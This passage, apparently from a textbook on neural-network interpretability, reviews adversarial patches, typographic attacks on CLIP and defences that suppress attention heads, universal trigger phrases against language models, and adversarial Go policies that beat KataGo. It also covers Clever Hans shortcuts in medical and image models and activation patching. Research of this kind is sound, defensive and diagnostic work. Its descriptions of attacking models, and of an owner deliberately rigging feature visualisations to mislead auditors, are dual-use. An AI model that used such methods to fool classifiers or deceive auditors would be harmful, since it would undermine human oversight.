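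| Version | Generator | Realism term (F) | One-class term (H) | Not-the-target term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without the generator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without realism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Without the one-class term | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Without the not-the-target term | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generator only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plain pixel patch | No | No | No | No |

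All seven versions started from a generated image and kept the pixel penalty and the random transformations. For each version, the researchers chose target classes at random and made patches until they had 250 that ResNet-50 did not assign to the target class when the patch was shown alone. They then measured the network's confidence in the target class when each patch appeared in 100 photographs.

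The plain pixel patch was the least effective at fooling the network, and only two versions produced a smaller share of disguised patches. The researchers estimated realism from another classifier's confidence in the disguise class, a rough substitute for human judgement. The full method and the version without the realism term scored best, so the generator and the other disguise terms were apparently enough to make the patches look realistic.

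Some patches were poorly disguised. One meant to produce the label "pufferfish" looked like a crane, but its colours and pattern also resembled a pufferfish's, and the details that made it look like a crane may have been hard to see at patch size. A person who knows the target class can also find traces of it that nobody would notice otherwise.

The patches also worked in the physical world. The researchers printed the ten most effective of another 100 patches and photographed each one beside nine household objects. The network's average confidence in the target class was 31%, more than half of what it had been on the computer, though it varied widely between photographs.

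Ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch, gave an average confidence of only 0.24%. An optimised patch can therefore have a much stronger effect than a real picture of the target class. Explaining a patch by what a person sees in it is risky, because a patch that looks like coloured balls might work because of a faint pattern inside them.

### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

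Casper and colleagues tested their interpretations as Carter and colleagues had, by pasting real objects into photographs. They made patches that caused the model to classify bees as flies, this time without the disguise terms, and looked for anything in the patches that resembled a natural object. The patches contained coloured circles, so they pasted a traffic light into photographs of bees. The model's classification of one photograph changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. In another test, blue objects shifted the model's classification of Indian elephants towards "African elephant".

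Feature visualisation would probably have missed both associations. When the researchers generated images to activate the class "fly", they found few signs of traffic lights, and images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". Visualisation generates an image of a class from scratch, whereas the attack finds what to add to an image of a bee to have it classified as a fly. Patches trained to have traffic lights classified as flies also looked different from those that worked on bees. The experiment therefore supports the association "bee plus traffic light gives fly", which is narrower than "traffic lights look like flies".

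The experiment doesn't show how common the error is. The researchers tried up to ten objects for each pair of classes and published the six photographs, out of 50, in which the chosen object most increased the network's confidence in the target class. Bees and flies also look alike, and the network was not very confident in the bee label to begin with. Casper and colleagues describe these tests as a proof of concept.

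The patches revealed associations even without a pasting test. Patches for "barbershop" had the stripes of a barber's pole, a sensible association for a network to learn. Patches for "bikini" contained a particular type of skin, which the researchers considered a harmful bias.

### Automating the search

A person had to look at every patch and think of the traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced this step with a search called SNAFUE. For each pair of classes, the program

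1. makes ten patches with the generator that turn the first class into the second;
2. runs these patches and 265,457 candidate images, nearly all natural, through the classifier and records the activations in the layer before the class scores;
3. picks the 300 candidates whose activations are most similar to those of a generated patch, leaving out any for which the wanted class is among the classifier's top ten answers;
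4. pastes these 300 into photographs of the first class and keeps the ten that raise the wanted class most.

The program has to compute the candidates' activations only once, and testing 300 candidates takes far less computation than testing all of them.

Earlier researchers, including Carter and colleagues, had reported successful attacks on nine pairs of ImageNet classes, and SNAFUE found working patches for all nine. Many of its patches showed the same features that people had found by hand. The researchers then ran it on every ImageNet class, each paired with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the resulting 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% worked on at least half of the photographs that the network didn't already assign to the target class.

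For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way. Of these, 10.4% worked at least half the time. These patches show part of the target object itself, so it is striking that patches of unrelated objects succeeded about two-thirds as often. In one example found by SNAFUE, adding a patch of a cat to a picture of a photocopier could make the network label it a printer.

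SNAFUE did much worse on classes that don't resemble each other. The researchers tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic-related objects, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for something else could kill someone. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although the generated patches usually did. The network may have few strong associations of this kind that natural objects can trigger, or the search may fail to find them.

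The successful patches suggest two sources of error. Patches of cats made the network label envelopes "carton", and patches of young children made it label tandem bicycles "tricycle". Both errors probably come from the training photographs, which may show more cats with cartons and more children on tricycles. Other pairs, such as black and white birds with killer whales or red cars with fiddler crabs, are hard to imagine in the same photograph. Casper and colleagues think the network represents the two things in each of these pairs similarly. They sorted the cases by judgement, and searching the training photographs would test the first explanation better. They also compared SNAFUE with other tools for helping people find trojans, which are flaws the researchers had planted in a network.

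### CLIP and the apple labelled "iPod"

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, made an error that people could exploit without optimisation. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, a user supplies candidate labels, and CLIP returns the label whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the user doesn't need to train CLIP on those labels first.

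*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that some units in CLIP's image network respond to one idea in several forms. According to a summary of the article, one unit responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that it used writing to classify pictures, he suggested attacking it with words.

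The attacks were simple. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a handwritten note with the word "iPod" made CLIP label an apple as an iPod, and that dollar signs over a poodle made it label the dog a piggy bank. The poodle example is more informative because Goh and colleagues could connect it to a unit that responds to both dollar signs and piggy banks. Someone who knew this could have predicted the error before trying the attack, just as they could have predicted the baseball's effect from the stitching.

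The picture contains an apple and the word "iPod", and neither candidate label describes both, so CLIP may have detected the apple even though it answered "iPod". Labels that mention the piece of paper greatly reduce the error. Part of the failure therefore comes from the user's choice of labels, although a program that sorts photographs automatically would still get the wrong label.

### The heads that carry written text

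Studies in 2025 and 2026 traced the error to particular parts of CLIP. The versions they examined use a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information about the whole picture. In each layer, several attention heads, each with its own attention weights, copy information between tokens.

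Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, wrote the name of a wrong class on ImageNet photographs and trained linear probes to identify the object and the word from the class token. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers but rose sharply in the second half, where the probes reached over 99% accuracy in identifying it. Attention produced these increases, while the other part of each layer tended to make both the object and the word harder to identify.

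To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the picture fell there. In the smallest model, a few heads had unusually high scores, all in the second half of the layers. The highest-scoring head also paid more attention to some ordinary photographs than to others, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in the photographs that received more attention. This suggests that the head responds to writing in general and not only to the added text.

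They tested whether the heads caused the error by changing how much information the class token took from the picture through them. The more it took, the more influence the written word had. In one example, reducing this amount raised the probability of "firearm" from 3.2% to 75.4% for a photograph of a firearm with the word "banana" on it. Unlike the probes, this experiment shows that CLIP uses the information about the word.

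Hufe and colleagues then built a defence by switching off the highest-scoring heads one at a time. They kept each change only if it helped against written labels, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a percentage point. They never switched off more than 10.1% of a model's heads in the final defence. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model. In a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions, misleading text had cut accuracy by up to 22%, and the defence recovered most of the loss.

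In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the same heads without labelled images. They trained a model, related to the sparse autoencoder, that finds learned features separately in each head. For each feature, they collected the images that activated it most and measured how similar those images were. The images for a Siamese cat feature look alike, while those for a feature that responds to the letters in "Tamron" have nothing else in common, so a head full of such text features gets a low similarity score. A second measure, based on how much the text in an image raises each feature's activation, picked out mostly the same heads.

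The table gives Liu and colleagues' results, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. The last three columns are for sets of pictures with misleading text.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
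| The same heads, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The averages do not show that the largest model lost 2.9 points on ordinary pictures, although the paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 1%. The loss fell to 0.4 points when heads were suppressed only if their output was unusually strong for a picture without text.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also attributes the weakness to a small "typographic reading circuit", and defines the defender's task as finding the fewest parts that carry the text while doing little damage to other abilities. This defence suits tasks such as diagnosis, where text in the picture should not matter, but it would take away a useful ability from someone who needs CLIP to read shop signs.

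The defence has other gaps. It stops the heads from writing to the class token, but many systems that answer questions about pictures also use the patch tokens, which still contain the text. Hufe and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence, because a gradient search can't optimise written words directly. Such an attacker could instead try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, using only queries to the model.

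### When visualisations and unit labels mislead

All these methods depend on someone giving a part of the network a name, such as "stitching" or "finance", and the name may be incomplete. A visualisation shows what excites a unit most, but the unit may also respond to other things. The baseball detector responded to at least two unrelated things, stitching and sharks, and a person who saw only the stitching would have had no reason to expect it to respond to sharks.

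A network's owner can also make a visualisation misleading on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues question the reliability of feature visualisations in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), using a principle similar to that of Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, and the owner adds a detector that tells photographs from the artificial images generated during visualisation. The unit still responds to dogs in photographs, but it now responds to flowers in artificial images. The visualisation therefore shows a flower, and an auditor names the unit "flower", although it has never responded to one in a photograph. The auditor could expose the trick by collecting the photographs that activate the unit.

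Photographs can also mislead. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, aimed at the ten classes that the networks ranked least likely. They then compared the ordinary and adversarial images that activated each unit most strongly. One unit in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to various objects other than birds, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to images of real birds.

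In all three networks that Dong and colleagues studied, the more a unit specialised in a few related classes, the less its response to adversarial images depended on what the images showed, and the more it depended on the attack's target class. They conclude that such units detect only patches that help to identify a class, and do not truly detect objects or their parts.

The bird-head unit may still be a bird-head detector even though an attacker can fool it. An attack that makes the network answer "bird" has to change some of the activations that lead to that answer, so it would be surprising if the unit did not respond. Ilyas and colleagues' work suggests another reading, in which the unit responds both to bird heads and to faint patterns that correlate with birds in the training data. On either reading, the label "bird head" describes how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs and gives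 no reason to trust it under attack.

Dong and colleagues addressed this by training networks to produce similar activations for an attacked picture and the original. This encourages a unit to respond when its object is present and not when it is absent, even under attack. That would make the unit's name more reliable, but only in networks trained this way.

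## Finding shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale can test whether a network confuses stitching with sharks' teeth, but someone has to suspect that confusion first. Many shortcuts raise no suspicion because they also work on the test data. Researchers have exposed such shortcuts in photograph classifiers, medical models, language models and a Go program, using a different method each time.

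### A source tag on horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on it. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which is 100% if every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one, was 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

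The researchers computed attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and passes it back one layer at a time. If a unit j has received credit Rⱼ, unit i in the layer below gets

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, and k runs over all the units that fed into j. A unit with a credit of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' credits add up to the score.

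For the deep network, the credit went to the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, most of it went to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. It also recognised boats by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

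Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade, although the scores contained a hint. The older classifier trailed the deep network by 34 percentage points on dogs and 13 on cows. When a weak model matches a strong one on only one class, it may have found an easier way to recognise that class.

### Clustering attribution maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at individual maps, which is too slow for a large dataset. They therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few from each. The program

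1. computes an attribution map for every picture of a class;
2. shrinks the maps to the same small size;
3. measures how similar the maps are and groups them by spectral clustering;
4. estimates how many distinct groups there are.

Spectral clustering treats the maps as points joined by links, which are strong between similar maps and weak or absent between different ones. The program computes a list of numbers called eigenvalues from the table of links. If the maps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. If a few weak links join the groups, four are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. The position of a jump in the sorted list therefore suggests how many strategies the classifier uses.

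SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one group, the credit went to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other signs of a riding event. In the last two groups, it went to the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network, which had learned to use the padding around pictures as evidence for "aeroplane". The network accepted only square pictures, so a program had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. Around an aeroplane, this padding was usually plain blue. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing the fault. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirms that the network relied on it.

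The method works best for shortcuts that occupy a separate part of the image. If a classifier recognised horses by the colour of their coats, the maps would highlight the horse, just as they would for a sound classifier. A person also has to decide which groups reflect faults, since hurdles are reasonable evidence for a horse in some settings.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scaled the analysis up to ImageNet and added a repair called Class Artifact Compensation. Developers can apply it during further training or by inserting layers that block the unwanted feature from passing deeper into the network. The paper reports that this significantly reduced the models' reliance on such features.

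### Shortcuts that other models inherit

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, whose activations other developers use to build their own models. A shortcut in one can therefore spread to many systems. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in models trained without class labels.

These models have no class score to explain, so the researchers explained why a model represented two pictures alike. They traced the similarity back to pairs of regions, one in each picture. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came partly from a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself. For photographs of fish, all three models responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish.

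The researchers then built classifiers on top of each model and tested them on pictures in which the shortcut no longer helped. For trucks, they put a logo on every picture. For fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

| Model and task | Ordinary test | Shortcut made useless |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Network trained with labels, trucks | 83.8% | 83.2% |
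| SimCLR, fish | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, fish | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels, fish | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text brought the model's accuracy on trucks with logos back to 85.0%. This changed the foundation model itself, so developers who build on it would not each have to make their own repair.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and they can do this just by recognizing a person in the middle of it. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text and faces in the picture often help it do so.

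The strangest failure came from a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which flags a product if its picture differs too much, pixel by pixel, from pictures of defect-free products. The researchers simulated a company switching to a better method of shrinking its photographs. The pictures improved, but the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Part of each anomaly score had come from fine grain that the better method smoothed away, so every score fell and more defects went unflagged. Blurring the input pictures almost eliminated this effect and slightly improved the detector's results on the original pictures.

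Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. A classifier built on it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays was 88.6% accurate, with the two classes weighted equally. The negative test images came from two collections, and every positive image came from the second. The classifier was right about all 45 negatives from the first collection but wrongly flagged 40% of the 25 from the second. The similarity maps showed that PubMedCLIP was matching written annotations on the X-rays.

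### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the hospital

Many of the COVID-19 detectors published in 2020 learned from data with the most extreme form of this defect, in which all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A model could classify every training and test image correctly by identifying which collection it came from, without using any signs of disease.

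DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors using two datasets. The first combined 112,120 negative images from one American hospital with 408 positive images that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. For the second, they took both negative and positive images from the region around Valencia, Spain, hoping that similar sources would leave fewer shortcuts. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

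DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On held-out images from the training dataset, both sets of models scored above 0.99. On the other dataset, one set scored 0.76 and the other 0.70. They lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or somewhat more, so the Spanish data had not prevented the problem.

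A drop of this size does not by itself prove that the models used shortcuts. Simpler models, which might have learned less about the hospitals, showed the same drop. The word "positive" could also have meant different things, because images chosen for publication probably show clearer signs of disease than those of everyone who tested positive. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19 in it.

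To find the shortcuts, the researchers used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the laterality marker, a letter that a radiographer places beside the patient to show left or right. Generators trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, or positive into negative, changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but often added or removed markers too.

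The researchers then edited the X-rays, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50% for the negative image. It fell only from above 99.99% to about 99% for the positive image, so other features of that image also supported the prediction. Both changes were much larger than those from 1,000 swaps of same-sized patches elsewhere. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive ones, multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by more than 600. These few edited images show that the models could use markers and posture, but not how much of the models' overall accuracy came from these features.

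Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had entered the body from the front or the back, almost as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If more men than women tested positive at every hospital, a model that used sex to predict a positive test would keep some of its accuracy at a new one. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease.

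DeGrave told the Allen School (2021) that doctors probably used such models rarely, if at all, because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

The researchers did not repair the detectors. Janizek told Physics World that new architectures had made little difference, while better data had made a large one, and the two students recommended that each hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. Later work gives this advice some support. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one kind of difference between the positive and negative images in a dataset. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of those three supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish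 dataset, whose negative images came from elsewhere. A collection can therefore pass such a check and still create a shortcut when combined with another.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcut learning as a major reason so few radiology models from the first year of the pandemic were fit for clinical use. It warns that more data doesn't necessarily help, and presents a program that flags images for a person to check before training.

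### Word overlap in place of meaning

The sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, on which a hundred copies of BERT differed so widely, come from a test called HANS. Here the researchers suspected the shortcut first and then wrote examples on which it would fail. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) proposed that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another might use any of three rules.

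| Rule: the second sentence follows if … | Example where the rule fails |
|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| it is a complete clause within the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

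The usual training set, MNLI, has few examples that would train a model not to use the first rule. Of its 392,702 examples, 2,158 fit the rule and 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a "not" or similar word only in the first sentence, so a model could classify them correctly by adding a second crude rule about negation.

HANS has 30 sentence patterns with 1,000 examples each. In half of the patterns, the second sentence follows from the first. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. BERT was 84.1% accurate on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the second sentence followed, but in most of the other cases they were right less than 10% of the time. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, and 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

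The models' errors were almost all on pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, as the three rules predict, so the difficulty of the sentences probably doesn't explain them. People recruited online did find the sentences hard, averaging 76% accuracy compared with 92% in earlier work on MNLI. But their errors were evenly divided, with 75% accuracy when the second sentence followed and 77% when it didn't.

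With 30,000 new examples built from the same 30 patterns added to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, to 84.4%. Two of the older models lost accuracy on MNLI, one by more than six points. BERT also improved on another research group's comparison sentences, a type that HANS doesn't contain, so it had learned more than the 30 patterns.

### Trigger phrases

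A gradient search can reveal shortcuts in language data that nobody has guessed. Wallace and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), looked for a short phrase t that produces a chosen wrong answer ỹ when a program adds it to almost any input:

minimise over t the average over x of L(θ, t + x, ỹ),

where t + x is the text with the phrase in front. The search uses the same gradient estimate as HotFlip, but averages it over many texts, so a successful phrase is likely to reflect a general habit of the model.

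One model judged whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, triggers cut the model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. One trigger was the word "nobody". The crowd workers who wrote the training sentences had often used such words when asked for a contradiction, and the model had learned to treat "nobody" as a sign of one. Developers could weaken this shortcut by adding training examples with "nobody" under every label.

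Longer triggers are harder to learn from. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that the search changes one word at a time, so it tends to produce nonsense when the trigger is several words long. Later researchers have generated whole phrases at once to make triggers more natural.

### Encircled stones in Go

A program can also score highly in games by following rules that fail in unusual positions. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played Atari Pinball better than people do, and found that its attribution maps did not highlight the flippers. The network moved the ball onto a valuable switch and kept it there by nudging the table, which would end the turn on most real machines. With a strong Go program, researchers had to train an opponent to find the weakness.

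In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a freely available program that plays far better than any person. It uses a neural network to judge positions and searches through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

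*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing good Go. It lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group around some of the opponent's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually failed to detect the threat until it was too late to save the group.

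The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, so more search did not remove the weakness. The search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network was wrong about most positions with a threatened ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it without a computer to beat a range of superhuman programs, so the fault is not specific to one network's weights.

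The internal cause is less clear. The researchers compared KataGo's activations on groups that formed a ring and groups that did not. One plausible explanation is that the network counts a group's empty neighbouring points by passing information from stone to stone. This would work for an open chain, but in a ring the information could travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same points twice. Rings are rare in ordinary play, so a network that learned by playing against itself would seldom lose a game to this error.

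KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the usual network with a vision transformer. New attacks using rings beat all three. The vision transformer shared the weakness, which is evidence against any explanation that depends on the older architecture alone.

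A retrained opponent won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's main developer added positions from that opponent to its training too. The researchers then trained another opponent, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. These rates are well below the original 97%, so the training made attacks harder. But the new attacks differed mainly in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly affect the best move, and people handle them easily. KataGo seems to have learned to deal with the rings it had seen and not with rings in general.

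### Searching for weak subgroups

All of these models had a group of inputs on which they did much worse than their average. If developers know which group each test example belongs to, they can find the weak ones by working out the accuracy for each. Kauffmann and colleagues could do this for the X-rays because they knew which collection each came from. Slice discovery looks for weak groups, or "slices", when nobody has recorded the groups in advance. A typical program

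1. runs the model on labelled examples and records its errors;
2. describes each example by the activations of a general-purpose network such as CLIP;
3. looks for clusters of similar examples with many errors;
4. shows them to a person, or compares them with written phrases to suggest a name, such as "trucks with logos".

The third step can produce false alarms. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% everywhere, and the program divides 10,000 examples into 500 clusters of 20. By chance, about 22 of the clusters will contain five or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 25%. If the program also uses the errors to draw the clusters, there will be more false alarms. Developers therefore need to collect new examples of a suspected group and test the model on those.

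Slice discovery also depends on the network in the second step. If that network represents X-rays the same way regardless of their laterality markers, no cluster will separate the markers. And if a shortcut works on every available example, as it did in the first COVID-19 dataset, there are no errors to cluster. Clustering attribution maps can still work in that case, because it doesn't depend on model errors.

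Behavioural checklists take the opposite approach and start from what the model ought to do. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues proposed the best-known version, CheckList, for language models in 2020. It has three kinds of test:

- Simple cases with a known answer. A model of sentiment should call "I didn't love the food" negative.
- Changes that should make no difference, such as replacing one person's name with another.
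- Changes that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "The service was terrible" should not make a review more positive.

HANS is in effect a long list of simple cases. DeGrave and colleagues took the same approach when they swapped the markers on X-rays, since a different letter in the corner should not change the diagnosis. Such tests need no access to the model's parameters, and a failure shows what went wrong. But they cover only what somebody thought to test, and nobody would have thought to add a source tag to a picture of a car before seeing the attribution maps.

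Language models can now help write these tests. A developer gives a language model samples of the inputs that the tested model got wrong and right, and asks how they differ. The answer might be that the wrong ones mention a date. A program then writes or finds new inputs with and without dates, runs the tested model on both, and returns the results to the language model so it can revise its guess. This combines slice discovery with a checklist, and is much faster than having people read the errors.

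The speed makes chance findings more common. If a language model proposes 40 false explanations and the program tests each at the usual 5% level, about two will pass. Generated inputs can also differ in more than the property being tested. For example, sentences with dates may also be longer or more formal. The best evidence comes from pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected property, like the X-rays with swapped markers.

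### When one shortcut replaces another

A model that stops using one shortcut still has to fit its training examples, and the next easiest rule may be another shortcut. If someone removed the source tags from the horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier could rely more heavily on the hurdles. Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods for reducing image classifiers' reliance on one known shortcut often increased their reliance on others.

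McCoy and colleagues' repair of BERT shows how badly this can go. To test whether the extra training examples had taught a general lesson, they left six of the 30 patterns out of those examples and then tested BERT on those six. They did this five times with different patterns, and one of the runs gave these results.

| First sentence / second sentence | Does the second follow? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
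|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | No | 0% | 100% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned." / "The managers heard the secretary." | No | 2% | 10% |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor." / "The senators ran." | No | 50% | 100% |
| "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager." / "The judges saw the athlete." | Yes | 98% | 20% |
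| "The actor and the professor shouted." / "The professor shouted." | Yes | 98% | 38% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors." / "The banker ran." | Yes | 100% | 3% |

The average over the six patterns fell from 58% to about 45%. BERT now rejected "The banker ran" almost as reliably as "The senators ran", apparently because it had learned to reject clauses of this kind without distinguishing "because" from "unless". In another of the five experiments, BERT scored 0% on passive examples where the second sentence did follow from the first. The researchers suggest that it had been trained on many passives where the second sentence did not follow, and had learned to reject them all. Some of what BERT learned did carry over, for example on sentences beginning with "certainly" or "probably".

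This is a strong objection to repairing one shortcut at a time and declaring success when the test for that shortcut improves, but a weaker objection to repairing shortcuts at all. BERT did well on all 30 patterns when the training data included all 30, because each crude rule then had counterexamples on both sides. But developers can supply counterexamples only for the rules they know about, so searching for other shortcuts is more important after a repair than before it.

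Developers can at least rerun their whole set of tests after each change, including cases where the old shortcut gave the right answer. A test containing only sentences that don't follow would have made BERT's new habit look like a complete success. Kauffmann and colleagues left a similar gap when they repaired CLIP. They restored its accuracy on trucks with logos but did not report results on the fish photographs after the change, so CLIP may rely on people's faces as much as before, or more.

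## Tracing a language model's errors to its internal representations

BERT's errors on clauses such as "The banker ran" suggested that it had learned a crude rule, but the tests covered only its inputs and answers. A researcher with white-box access can also look for the cause of an error inside the model. The researcher first finds a prompt on which the model reliably makes the error, then records the activations on that prompt and works out which learned features, or which single units, are active. Finally, the researcher changes some of those activations while the model runs and checks whether the error goes away.

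The first two steps prove little without the last. A prompt activates many features, and many of them represent routine properties of the text, such as the presence of numbers. Someone who reads the list will often find a few features that could explain the error, even if they did not cause it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching changes a model's activations by copying them from one run into another. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which should lead to "Austin", and the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which should lead to "Sacramento". A researcher

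1. runs the model on the Oakland prompt and saves the activations;
2. runs it on the Dallas prompt but, at one layer and one token, overwrites the activations with the saved ones;
3. lets the remaining layers finish the computation;
4. measures how far the answer has moved from Austin towards Sacramento.

Suppose the score for Austin minus the score for Sacramento is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt. If a patch lowers the difference from 4 to −1, it has moved the difference five-eighths of the way to its Oakland value. Repeating the patch at every layer and token maps where the model carries information about the state.

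To study an error, the researcher pairs the prompt that fails with a similar one that works. Copying activations from the working run into the failing run tests whether they are enough to repair the error, and copying in the other direction tests whether the failing run's activations are enough to cause it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two signals is enough to produce the wrong answer, replacing only one of them won't repair the error, although adding it to a working run would cause the error. A failed repair therefore doesn't rule out the replaced activations as a cause.

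The researcher could set the activations to zero instead, but this raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for an attribution, because the model may never produce zeros there. Saved activations come from a real run, but patching them in still creates an unusual mixture of two prompts. The patch also replaces everything the layer represents at that token, so it shows more clearly where the relevant information is than what it is.

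### Attribution graphs

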